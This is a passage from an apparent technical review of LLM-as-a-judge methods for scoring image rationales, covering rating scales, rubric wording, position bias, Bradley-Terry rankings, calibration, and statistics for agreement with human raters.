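Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the number of levels on the rating scale. Ten recent models each scored the sentiment or toxicity of more than 500 sentences, and the researchers converted all the scores to a 1–7 scale to compare them with human ratings. The average error was 0.44 points on the finer scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) and 0.55 on the coarser ones (1–7, and −3 to 3). Part of this gap comes from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31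 points on average, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" when it was supposed to be the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic.

*RPC-Bench* also found that scores with decimals matched human assessments better than whole-number scores, which clustered. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use stored memories, compared rubrics with five to ten levels and chose five because its three judges agreed most often with that number. But it used only 30 samples, and judges with fewer levels have fewer ways to disagree. A scale from 0 to 5 with decimals seems compatible with most of these results. I expect the same for judges of images, though none of these four tests shows it.

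The wording of the rubric probably matters more than the length of the scale. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria from the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591, while removing the reference answer lowered it only to 0.638. Describing only levels 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, which suggests that judges can infer the levels in between. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing a detailed essay rubric with a generic one lowered a measure of agreement with human graders from 0.638 to 0.561.

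*ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that adding concrete examples to expert-written criteria improved agreement with people, but having a language model expand the criteria reduced it by 15–20%, likely because the additions changed the meaning and emphasis. Long rubrics also require more computation, because the judge has to process every level description again for every item (*RubriX*, 2026). For a rationale about an image, it seems sensible to write concrete descriptions of the best and worst levels, with an example of each, and to add more only if a check against human scores shows a benefit.

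### The same number from different judges

A 4 from one judge may not mean the same as a 4 from another, even when both use the same rubric. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) gives an example with multimodal judges, although they scored drawings and not rationales. Eight text-only language models wrote short programs that drew small pictures, and two open multimodal models scored nearly 13,000 of these pictures from 0 to 5 on five criteria. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave an average score of 2.79 and InternVL3-8B gave 3.69, but both judges ranked the eight drawing models in the same order.

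Changing the judge would therefore not change the models' ranking, but it would change how many of them pass a fixed mark. Nedungadi and colleagues set their pass mark at 3.0. If that mark were applied to the models' overall averages, three of the eight would pass with Qwen as the judge and seven with InternVL.

The judges could also produce an identical ranking without agreeing closely on individual pictures. Each model's average covers about 1,600 pictures, which removes most of the noise, and the averages were far apart, ranging from 1.75 to 3.57 with Qwen as the judge. On individual pictures the judges agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.54. That is enough agreement for ranking models, but probably not for deciding whether to keep a particular rationale.

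Judges can differ in how they rank rationales as well as in how high they score them. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared eight judges of written art critiques. OpenAI's models gave average scores of 4.1–4.5 and Anthropic's Claude models gave 3.4–4.0, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 evidently also disagreed about which critiques were better. Their intraclass correlation was −0.50 on 150 samples. The paper describes this as a mismatch of scales, but a constant difference in level can't make the correlation negative. With two judges, it is negative only if critiques that get higher scores from one tend to get lower scores from the other.

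If a judge's only fault is that it scores too high or too low overall, a researcher can correct it with a sample of human scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) maps a text judge's scores onto the distribution of human scores, which reduces excess severity or leniency. The mapping preserves order, so it can't fix a wrong ranking or separate two rationales with the same score.

The meaning of a score also depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues converted scores from the three scales to a common range and measured how well each judge's scores agreed across them. The intraclass correlation averaged about 0.94 on sentence similarity, a fairly objective task, and 0.74 on open-ended questions, where it was 0.48 for the weakest judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, and found that a more detailed prompt made them stricter. Wrongly accepted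 answers made up 81% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long one, but overall accuracy barely changed.

Changing the judge had a larger effect than changing the prompt in most tests, and no model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten for toxicity under four combinations of prompt and scale, but ninth under two others. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35–37%, which supports using several judges rather than relying on one as the most accurate.

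### Partial credit

The middle of the scale is also hard because a grader who finds an error has to decide how much of the remaining work deserves credit. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval*, using mathematics problems without images. They collected 224 handwritten exam answers to 14 high-school problems, each answer scored by an expert. They then gave four models the problem, the transcribed answer and a reference solution with points for each step.

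The best judge matched the expert's score exactly on 38% of answers. The share of scores off by two points or more ranged from 26% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A second human grader matched the expert on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and was never off by two points, so an ambiguous rubric can't explain the judges' disagreement with the expert.

One student made an algebra mistake near the start of a trigonometry problem and then worked correctly with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake and called it a major error, but gave 11 because it awarded credit for the later steps. Another student wrote "By the Law of Cosines" and stated the correct side lengths without showing any algebra. Gemini inferred that the student had done the work and gave 14, while the expert gave 9. Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 answers on which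 Gemini was off by at least two points. They attributed 26 of these discrepancies to how severely an error was penalized, 20 to gaps in the logic, and 18 to missing or unconventional steps.

The judges did better on solutions written by language models for the same problems. Gemini matched the expert on 68% of these and was off by two points or more on 13%. These results are more relevant to most rationales about images, which are also written by models. The gap also means that a judge validated on model-written rationales may do much worse on explanations written by people.

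Partial credit is also an issue for rationales about images. If a model misreads one bar in a chart but then calculates correctly, a judge might give the rationale a 4 for the later steps, or a 1 if it considers the misreading disqualifying. The rubric should state which is right, but instructions may not be enough. Mao and colleagues tried three other ways of prompting Gemini, including an explicit verification step and a vote among several agents, and all of them increased the share of large errors. Even with two graded answers to the same problem as examples, exact agreement stayed below 40% for both Gemini and Qwen.

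## Choosing between two rationales

When comparing two answers, the judge doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for an error. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. The judge receives an image, a question and two candidate answers labeled A and B. It must weigh correctness, completeness, relevance and the absence of unsupported claims, then return the letter of the better answer with a brief reason.

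A careful researcher then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the judge picks the correct console rationale over the false one in both orders, the correct one wins. If the judge answers A both times, it has picked a different rationale each time, and the researcher has to decide how to record the result.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a rationale because of its position in the prompt, and it can reverse a result. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a judge compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edits won 55.6% of comparisons when they came first and 20.2% when they came second. The average is about 38%, so always showing the human edit first would have wrongly suggested that the judge preferred the human edits. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have exposed the bias, because repeated runs mostly gave the same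 result.

Many researchers put the two rationales in random order instead of running both orders, as Yamaguchi and Nishida did. Over many questions, each system comes first about half the time, so neither gains an advantage from its position. But position bias still makes the difference between the systems look smaller. Suppose a judge picks A regardless of content in 20% of pairs, and otherwise prefers the better system's rationale nine times in ten. The better system's win rate will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, instead of 90%. Nobody can tell which verdicts depended on position, which matters whenever someone uses them individually, for example to select training data.

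Multimodal models that compare two answers about an image change their verdicts fairly often when the order of the answers is swapped. In *MLLM-Bench*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare models' answers to questions about images, and it kept its verdict after the swap in 80.3% of pairs. The verdicts in the remaining fifth were split fairly evenly between the two positions, so the bias nearly canceled out on average. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks that pair an image and a question with a better and a worse written response. It kept its verdict in 80.1% of pairs on VL-RewardBench and 86.3% on Multimodal RewardBench.

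A judge can choose the same response in both orders and still be wrong. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4.1 chose the better response in both orders for only 52.9% of pairs and the worse response in both orders for about 27%. Reversing the order can't reveal the errors in that second group.

Laskar and colleagues tested judges on VL-RewardBench translated into 25 languages and measured position bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two orders in which a pair of responses can be shown. Among open models, the average difference ranged from 2.5 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 55.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B. InternVL-3.5-2B's average accuracy was 53.6%, which implies roughly 82% in one order and 26% in the other. Among the stronger closed models, GPT-5-Mini had the least bias and Grok-4.1-Fast had a great deal.

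On questions about charts, the open models' differences between the two orders were only 0.9 to 6.2 points, but this measure can miss position bias. If the better answer came first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picked A would be right half the time in either order, so the difference would be zero. Counting how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped avoids this problem.

The direction of the bias depends on the judge. The twelve text judges tested in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026), also on text, found the opposite bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 comparisons in which order affected the verdict, the model chose the second position both times in 794 and the first both times in one. The size of the bias also varies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*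 (2025) reports that when the order was swapped, verdicts on text failed to reverse properly in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

Changing the labels does not seem to reduce position bias much. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among three or four images labeled with arbitrary two-character codes instead of letters. It still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance.

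### Combining the two orders

The most cautious approach is to record a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the rationales. This can discard a lot of data. *WARP* (2026), which did this with text judges, reports tie rates from 46% to 71%. *ReCAST* (2026) describes a protocol for comparing generated images that credits one win per order, so each side gets one win when the verdict changes. For a win rate, this is the same as counting a tie as half a win.

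If the judge's probabilities are available, the researcher can average them across both orders before choosing a winner. Suppose the judge gives the correct console rationale a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdict changes with the order, but the average is 65%, which favors the correct rationale.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on text. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, averaging before picking a winner raised accuracy on one benchmark from 56.7% to 73.1%, with a tie counting as half correct. The unstable verdicts evidently still contained useful information. Rounding the averaged preference to a certain win left accuracy almost the same but increased the squared error from 0.222 to 0.265, so it was better to keep the preference as a probability.

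Another option is to judge the unstable pairs again. Jwa and colleagues did this with prompts that GPT-4.1 wrote for each case and improved as it went along. On VL-RewardBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8%, while the share judged incorrectly in both rose by only two percentage points. The whole procedure processed 3.9 times as much text as a single comparison of each pair.

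Judges can also declare ties themselves. Wang and colleagues found that Llama was slightly more accurate when it had to pick a winner (74.2%) than when it could declare a tie (73.2%) or choose among five levels of preference (70.0%). But every pair in that test had a labeled winner, so a tie could never be fully correct. When two rationales make the same claims in different words, a tie is the right answer, and forcing a choice only makes position bias more likely to determine the result.

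### From verdicts to a ranking

A win rate is the simplest summary of many verdicts, but it depends on how the researcher counts ties. Ge and colleagues compared each model with a fixed baseline, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, on 420 questions. The newer LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B won 194 comparisons, tied 136 and lost 90. Ge and colleagues divided wins by all comparisons, including ties, which gave a win rate of 46%. This put the model below the baseline's nominal 50%, although it had won more than twice as often as it lost. Counting each tie as half a win would have given 62%, and excluding ties would have given 68%.

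Win rates against different opponents are also hard to compare, because some opponents are easier to beat. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a strength q_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j))).

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, which corresponds to a difference in strength of ln 3, or about 1.10. These differences add up, so A's strength exceeds C's by about 2.20. The model therefore predicts that A beats C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.20)), or about 90%, even if nobody has compared them.

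With more systems, the observed win rates rarely fit the formula exactly, so a program finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Leaderboards often convert the strengths into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points.

The formula does not account for ties. Researchers can count each tie as half a win for each system or use Davidson's extension of the model, as *LLMAdBench* (2026) does for human preferences. The extension treats a tie as a third outcome that is most likely when the two systems are equally strong.

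### Verdicts that form a cycle

Bradley-Terry assumes that a single number can describe each system's strength. This assumption fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no three numbers satisfy q_A > q_B > q_C > q_A. If the judge always gave these three verdicts, the best fit would be three equal strengths, and the model would predict a 50% win rate in each comparison even though the same system won every time.

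A judge's verdicts are intransitive if it prefers rationale A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen without any mistake by the judge. Suppose the rationales rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on completeness; and C, A, B on clarity. A judge that prefers whichever rationale is better on more criteria will choose A over B for accuracy and clarity, B over C for accuracy and completeness, and C over A for completeness and clarity.

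*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences are intransitive with text. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from three chat models at a time, seeing each pair in both orders. Its verdicts were intransitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were similarly good.

These figures include cases where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, with any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts such cases as violations. These cases seem fairly harmless, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie threshold, the rate fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%.

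Position bias appears to cause many of the violations. For the three most similar models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences stayed the same after every swap in order on 217 instructions, and only one of these was intransitive. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 were intransitive. Allowing explicit ties led to more violations. When the judge also wrote out its reasoning, the number of intransitive instructions, counted without the threshold, rose from 47 to 92.

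However, transitive verdicts aren't necessarily good. Without the tie threshold, GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on at most 2% of instructions, but presentation order affected at least one of its comparisons on more than 96%. A judge that always preferred the longer rationale would never produce a cycle, and neither would one that misread the photograph the same way every time and chose the rationale that best matched its misreading.

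Cycles on individual questions mostly disappear in averages. Xu and colleagues found none among the overall win rates of 20 models when they showed the judge each pair in both orders, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 served as the baseline.

They therefore compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths. After a correction for response length, the resulting ranking ordered 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently from human votes, compared with 17 for a ranking based on comparisons with one baseline. This small improvement required roughly ten times as many comparisons.

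Cycle rates vary widely among other text judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for summaries. Most of those cycles were in a few documents, and the typical document had none. Repairing the cycles rarely improved the overall ranking, so they may be more useful for showing which items a person should check.

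### The number of calls

Comparing every pair of n rationales takes n(n − 1)/2 calls to the judge, or twice that with both orders. Ten rationales need 45 calls in one order or 90 in both, compared with 10 ratings. A hundred need 4,950 or 9,900, compared with 100 ratings. Each comparison also takes more computation than a rating because the prompt contains two rationales, and the judge has to process the image again on every call unless the software can reuse the earlier result.

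Some methods take fewer calls than comparing every pair. A knockout tournament can pick the best of ten rationales in nine comparisons, or 18 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best rationale. Comparing each of the ten with an outside baseline in both orders takes 20 calls, and the result then depends on the baseline.

Xu and colleagues propose ranking models with a tournament that works like a binary search. Each new model first faces a random opponent, and then models whose estimated strength is close to its own. A model joining a leaderboard of 20 would face about five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from a full tournament. The method relies on many questions per opponent. With ten rationales for a single question, each strength estimate would depend on one or two verdicts.

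### When both rationales are wrong

A preference can't show that both rationales are wrong. Ge and colleagues give an example in which two models estimate the height of a woman standing between two very tall basketball players. One answers about 3 feet, and the other answers around 5 feet or less. The criteria given to GPT-4-Turbo put her height between 165 and 175 centimeters, or roughly 5 feet 5 to 5 feet 9. GPT-4-Turbo chose the second answer, which is clearly better but still wrong.

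The prompt let GPT-4-Turbo decline to choose if both answers had significant factual errors, and give that as the reason. This is more informative than an ordinary tie, which could also mean that both answers are excellent. However, the example shows that a judge may not use the option. A safer check is to rate the winner separately against a rubric, which adds one call per pair.

Rankings have the same limitation. Adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry strength leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the strengths whether the best system writes good rationales or only better ones than the other systems.

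### How much to trust a preference probability

A verdict of A or B also doesn't show how close the comparison was. The probability the judge assigns to the chosen letter might, but only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts given a probability of 90% are correct.

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, tested how closely GPT-4o's confidence as a judge matched its accuracy. GPT-4o chose the better of two generated images, rather than the better of two rationales. They grouped its verdicts by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With a single randomly chosen prompt, this calibration error was 0.260, where 0 is perfect.

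Averaging the probabilities from ten wordings of the instruction reduced the error to 0.142 and raised accuracy from 67% to 80%. The proposed method groups similar images and uses 20 pairs with known human preferences to learn which wordings work best for each group. It reduced the error further, to 0.091, with 82% accuracy.

They also tested GPT-4o on pairs where neither image should have been preferred, so the ideal confidence was 50%. Its average confidence was 84% with one prompt, 66% with the simple average and 71% with their method. Averaging several wordings therefore seems worthwhile even without labeled examples. The error rates may differ for rationales, so a researcher would need to check the probabilities against human preferences for pairs of rationales.

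As with ratings, asking the judge to reason first can make its probabilities less informative. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's probabilities for text comparisons were almost always close to 0 or 1 after it wrote an explanation, even though some of the verdicts were wrong.

If a judge's probabilities are unavailable, a cruder sign of uncertainty is whether its verdict changes when the order of the pair is reversed. In Jwa and colleagues' VL-RewardBench results, GPT-4.1 was right on 66% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. On the other pairs, it was necessarily right in only one of the two orders. Sending only those pairs to human raters would therefore leave about a third of the remaining verdicts wrong.

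## How agreement with human raters is measured

Researchers usually have to compare a judge's verdict with a human one to decide whether it is right. Papers summarize these comparisons with at least seven statistics, and the same judge can score perfectly on one and below zero on another.

### Agreement between verdicts

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict:

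p_o = matches / n.

The agreement rate does not correct for agreement by chance. If people accept 95% of the rationales in a sample, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 95% of the time. On a five-point scale, the rate also counts a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the human gave a 5.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

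Here p_e is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the human kept their overall verdict frequencies but gave their verdicts independently. It equals the judge's frequency for each verdict multiplied by the human's, summed over all verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports results from a text-only check of answers to legal questions. The judge and the human raters both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so they agreed on 88.3%. Overall, the judge accepted 62.1% and the raters 72.0%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74. The agreement rate and kappa don't show that nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the judge rejected and the raters accepted. These made up 10.8%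 of all answers, while those that the judge accepted and the raters rejected made up only 0.9%.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. A judge that is right about 90% of good rationales and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the rationales are good, but 0.43 if 95% of them are good. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, so comparing kappas from two datasets can be misleading.

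Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance).

Cohen's weighted kappa usually uses quadratic weights, which make the penalty the squared difference between the two scores. Confusing a 1 with a 5 is therefore penalized 16 times as heavily as confusing a 4 with a 5. The result depends on the choice of weights, and the formula works for only two raters at a time.

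Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form but allows any number of raters and missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole dataset. Researchers can define disagreement to suit unordered categories, ranks or numbers. Alpha doesn't depend on who gave which rating, so a low value could mean that the judge is the outlier or that the people disagree among themselves.

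### Agreement between scores

The intraclass correlation splits the variation in scores by its source. The version for absolute agreement is

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error),

where V_items is the variance due to differences between the rationales, V_raters is the variance due to some raters being more generous than others, and V_error is the rest. A second version, for consistency, drops V_raters and so does not penalize a judge for being generous. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

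Pearson's correlation measures how closely the judge's scores y follow a straight-line function of the human scores x:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves it unchanged. Spearman's rho applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Kendall's tau compares the items two at a time:

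τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that judge and human put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, they order a share (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs the same way. This simple version leaves out tied pairs, which can be a large share of the data when judges use a five-point scale.

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose a person rates four rationales 1, 2, 3 and 4. One judge scores each rationale a point higher, giving 2, 3, 4 and 5. Another swaps the first two scores and the last two, giving 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both judges are off by exactly one point on every rationale.

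| Statistic | Judge that adds a point | Judge that swaps neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A judge that adds a point to every score keeps the rationales in the same order but gives too many of them a passing score when the pass mark is fixed, as does Nedungadi and colleagues' more generous judge of drawings.

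A judge's ratings can differ from human ratings by a nearly constant amount. In *LegalWorld* (2026), which has models act out legal cases in text, people rated the authenticity of the proceedings 0.96 points higher on average than the judge did. The average absolute difference was 1.05, so the offset accounted for nearly all of it. But for a second criterion, the average difference ranged from 0.42 for the lawyer's role to 1.31 for the client's, so adding one constant to the judge's ratings would not have corrected both.

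A high correlation with human scores is only weak evidence that a judge's scores match them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges of text, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which compared each judge's kappa with the kappa between human raters.

Correlations also depend on how much the rationales' human scores vary. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with human scores on one set of rationales, the correlation drops to about 0.44 on a set whose human scores are half as spread out, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Selecting a more varied sample raises the correlation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 text samples chosen to include low, middling and high judge scores, and the paper warns that this choice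 raises the agreement statistics.

### A worked example

Yamaguchi and Nishida's human check is a good example of how these statistics apply. They reported a Spearman correlation of 0.70 for the ratings and 96% agreement for the preferences.

Both numbers are uncertain. If the 96% means 96 matches in 100 independent comparisons, its 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 98%. If the ratings are 100 independent pairs of scores, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.58 to 0.79.

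Kappa for the preferences depends on how often the judge and the raters preferred each method in the checked sample, which Yamaguchi and Nishida do not report. Two invented sets of counts, both without ties, show how much this matters. In the first, judge and human both prefer the new method in 90 comparisons and both prefer the baseline in six, and the remaining four are split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. Each then prefers the new method 92% of the time, and

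κ = (0.96 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.73.

In the second case, the judge and the human both prefer the new method in 96 comparisons and disagree on the other four, again split evenly, so they never agree on a win for the baseline. Each prefers the new method 98% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.961 and kappa is about zero. The win rates above 90% in the main experiment are compatible with either case.

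If the 100 samples included rationales from both methods, much of the 0.70 correlation could also come from the judge's ability to tell the methods apart. With Qwen3-VL-8B on GQA, the average relevance scores were 1.08 for the baseline and 3.52 for the new method. Suppose the judge and the human both give these averages, and their scores within each method vary independently with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation would be about 0.60, even though the judge couldn't tell good rationales from bad ones by the same method. The 0.70 also covers three criteria, and the judge may be much better at one than another.

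### Comparing a correlation with an agreement rate

To put the two figures on the same scale, one can convert the correlation into the share of pairs that the judge would order correctly.

Pick two rationales at random, and take the difference between their human scores and the difference between their judge scores. The judge orders the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, the differences do too, with the same r, and the probability of a correct order is

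P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

For r = 0.70, this gives 0.5 + 0.775 / 3.142, or about 75%. The formula takes Pearson's r, but converting from Spearman's rho changes the result by less than one percentage point. A correlation of 0.90 gives 86%. Getting 96% of random pairs right would take a correlation of about 0.99.

The 75% is only a rough guide because of the assumptions behind the conversion. It assumes continuous, normally distributed scores, but scores from 1 to 5 are discrete and include ties. It also assumes that the human scores are correct and that the rationales are paired at random. Random pairs would usually concern different images, while a preference compares two rationales about the same image.

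The assumption about random pairs probably matters most. A judge with a correlation of 0.70 would correctly order about 64% of pairs whose human scores differ by half a standard deviation, 76% at one standard deviation, 92% at two and 96% at 2.5. The new method's rationales were much better than the baseline's on average, so many of the pairs were presumably easy. The same judge could produce both of Yamaguchi and Nishida's figures, so they are not evidence that preferences are more reliable than ratings.

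### Agreement between people as a benchmark

Whether 75% agreement or a kappa of 0.7 is good depends on how well people agree with each other on the same task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a text benchmark of harmful patterns in chatbot replies, makes this comparison. Six annotators each labeled 30 replies for violations of a rubric. Individual annotators agreed with the judge on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71) and with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). The figure for agreement between annotators comes from only 90 comparisons, so the gap could easily be noise.

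Other papers compare a judge's agreement with an average of several people to the agreement between two individuals. This favors the judge, because averaging removes some of the human noise. In *M-GATE* (2026), a text benchmark of grammar and translation, the mean of three judges had a correlation of 0.78 with the mean of three people, and the paper describes this as at least as high as agreement among the people, whose scores correlated at about 0.71 in pairs. But if the correlation between two interchangeable raters is r, the correlation between the means of two panels of k such raters is

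kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.71 and k = 3, this is 0.88. A second panel of three people would probably have matched the first better than the judges did.

A judge can still outperform a typical expert after the same correction. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), also on text, reports a correlation of 0.715 between the judge and the mean of 16 experts, and an average correlation of 0.158 between two experts. By similar reasoning, a single expert's correlation with the mean of the other 15 would be about 0.34. The judge's correlation is still higher, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the two reported figures.

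In *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), five models described 209 visual puzzles before solving them. GPT-5.2 marked each description as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference description that people had verified. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of the 1,045 descriptions, with a kappa of 0.86. This agreement is strong, but the reference descriptions made the task fairly easy.

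Pooling the five models also raises kappa. The judge accepted 12% of LLaVA-1.6's descriptions and 92% of GPT-4o's, so telling weak models from strong ones is enough to produce a lot of agreement beyond chance. For GPT-4o alone, the agreement rate was 92.3%, but kappa would be only about 0.46 if people accepted the same share of its descriptions as the judge did.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, and it gave the same label as GPT-5.2 on 97.4% of the descriptions. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but it is weaker evidence that the labels were accurate, because judges from different companies can evidently share many of the same errors. GPT-5.2's labels differed from the human annotators' on about 75 descriptions and from Claude's on about 27. Since there were only two possible labels, Claude must have given the same label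 as GPT-5.2 in at least 48 of the 75 cases where GPT-5.2 differed from the annotators.

Agreement was much lower in Kang and colleagues' check. Ten trained annotators ranked three chains of thought for each of 100 questions about images, without seeing the correct answer. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.55 for how well the chains were grounded in the image and 0.48 for coherence. The annotators' trust ratings, from 1 to 5, had an alpha of 0.51. Three language models scored chains from 1 to 5 for grounded reasoning, with an alpha of 0.63, and their ranking matched the human majority on 72% of items.

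People ranked Kang and colleagues' own method first for groundedness in 62% of cases, so if a match means choosing the same best chain, a judge that always chose that method would have matched them about that often. The 72% match rate is well above the third expected from guessing, but only about ten percentage points above this baseline. The paper also doesn't mention giving the judges the images. The check supports the overall ranking of the methods better than it supports any single verdict.

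### When raters disagree

Agreement between people can be low even when they rate carefully. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people compared pairs of texts that the researchers had selected as subjective cases. Two raters agreed on 62.1% of overall preferences but on 92.3% of comparisons of a single attribute. They mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently. This supports asking about each criterion separately, though the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

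Disagreement among raters also limits how well any judge can do. If people split 60 to 40 on every item, no judge can agree with a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority reaches that limit, but its verdicts don't show the split. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on text questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas. The models were often neutral when answering the questions but usually took a side when judging answers written by another copy of the same model. This happened both in pointwise ratings and in pairwise preferences with ties allowed.

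Averaging human scores can be even more misleading when the raters come from groups with different standards. *Jury Duty* collected ratings from five U.S. and five mainland Chinese annotators on 626 items, each an image with a question about how good, plausible or appropriate something in it was. In one example, the paper says people associate convenience-store food with low quality in the United States but with fresh, reliable meals in mainland China.

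Ratings were consistent within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 for the U.S. annotators and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and the averages differed by 1.77 points on a five-point scale. The groups disagreed about how to rate the images even though they had evidently recognized what each one showed, since they agreed about which culture it belonged to.

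Six multimodal models rated the same images. Their average error was 1.37 points against the U.S. ratings and 1.03 against the Chinese ratings. On the Chinese images alone, the errors were 1.83 against the U.S. ratings and 0.94 against the Chinese ratings. Much of this difference arose because the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese annotators more often gave the higher ratings on disputed items. Telling the models to answer as an American reduced the difference without eliminating it, and showing them examples of U.S. ratings did not help.

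If one group gives an image a 2 and the other gives it a 4, a judge that answers 3 matches the pooled average but is one point away from each group. *Jury Duty* therefore recommends reporting agreement with each group separately. The researchers chose many of the items because they expected the groups to disagree on them, so the correlation of −0.12 doesn't apply to images in general. The ratings are also of scenes, not written rationales.

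### Single verdicts and whole systems

Like the judges of drawings, a judge of rationales can be unreliable on single items and still rank systems well. If its error on one rationale has a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging over 400 independent rationales reduces the standard error to 0.05 points.

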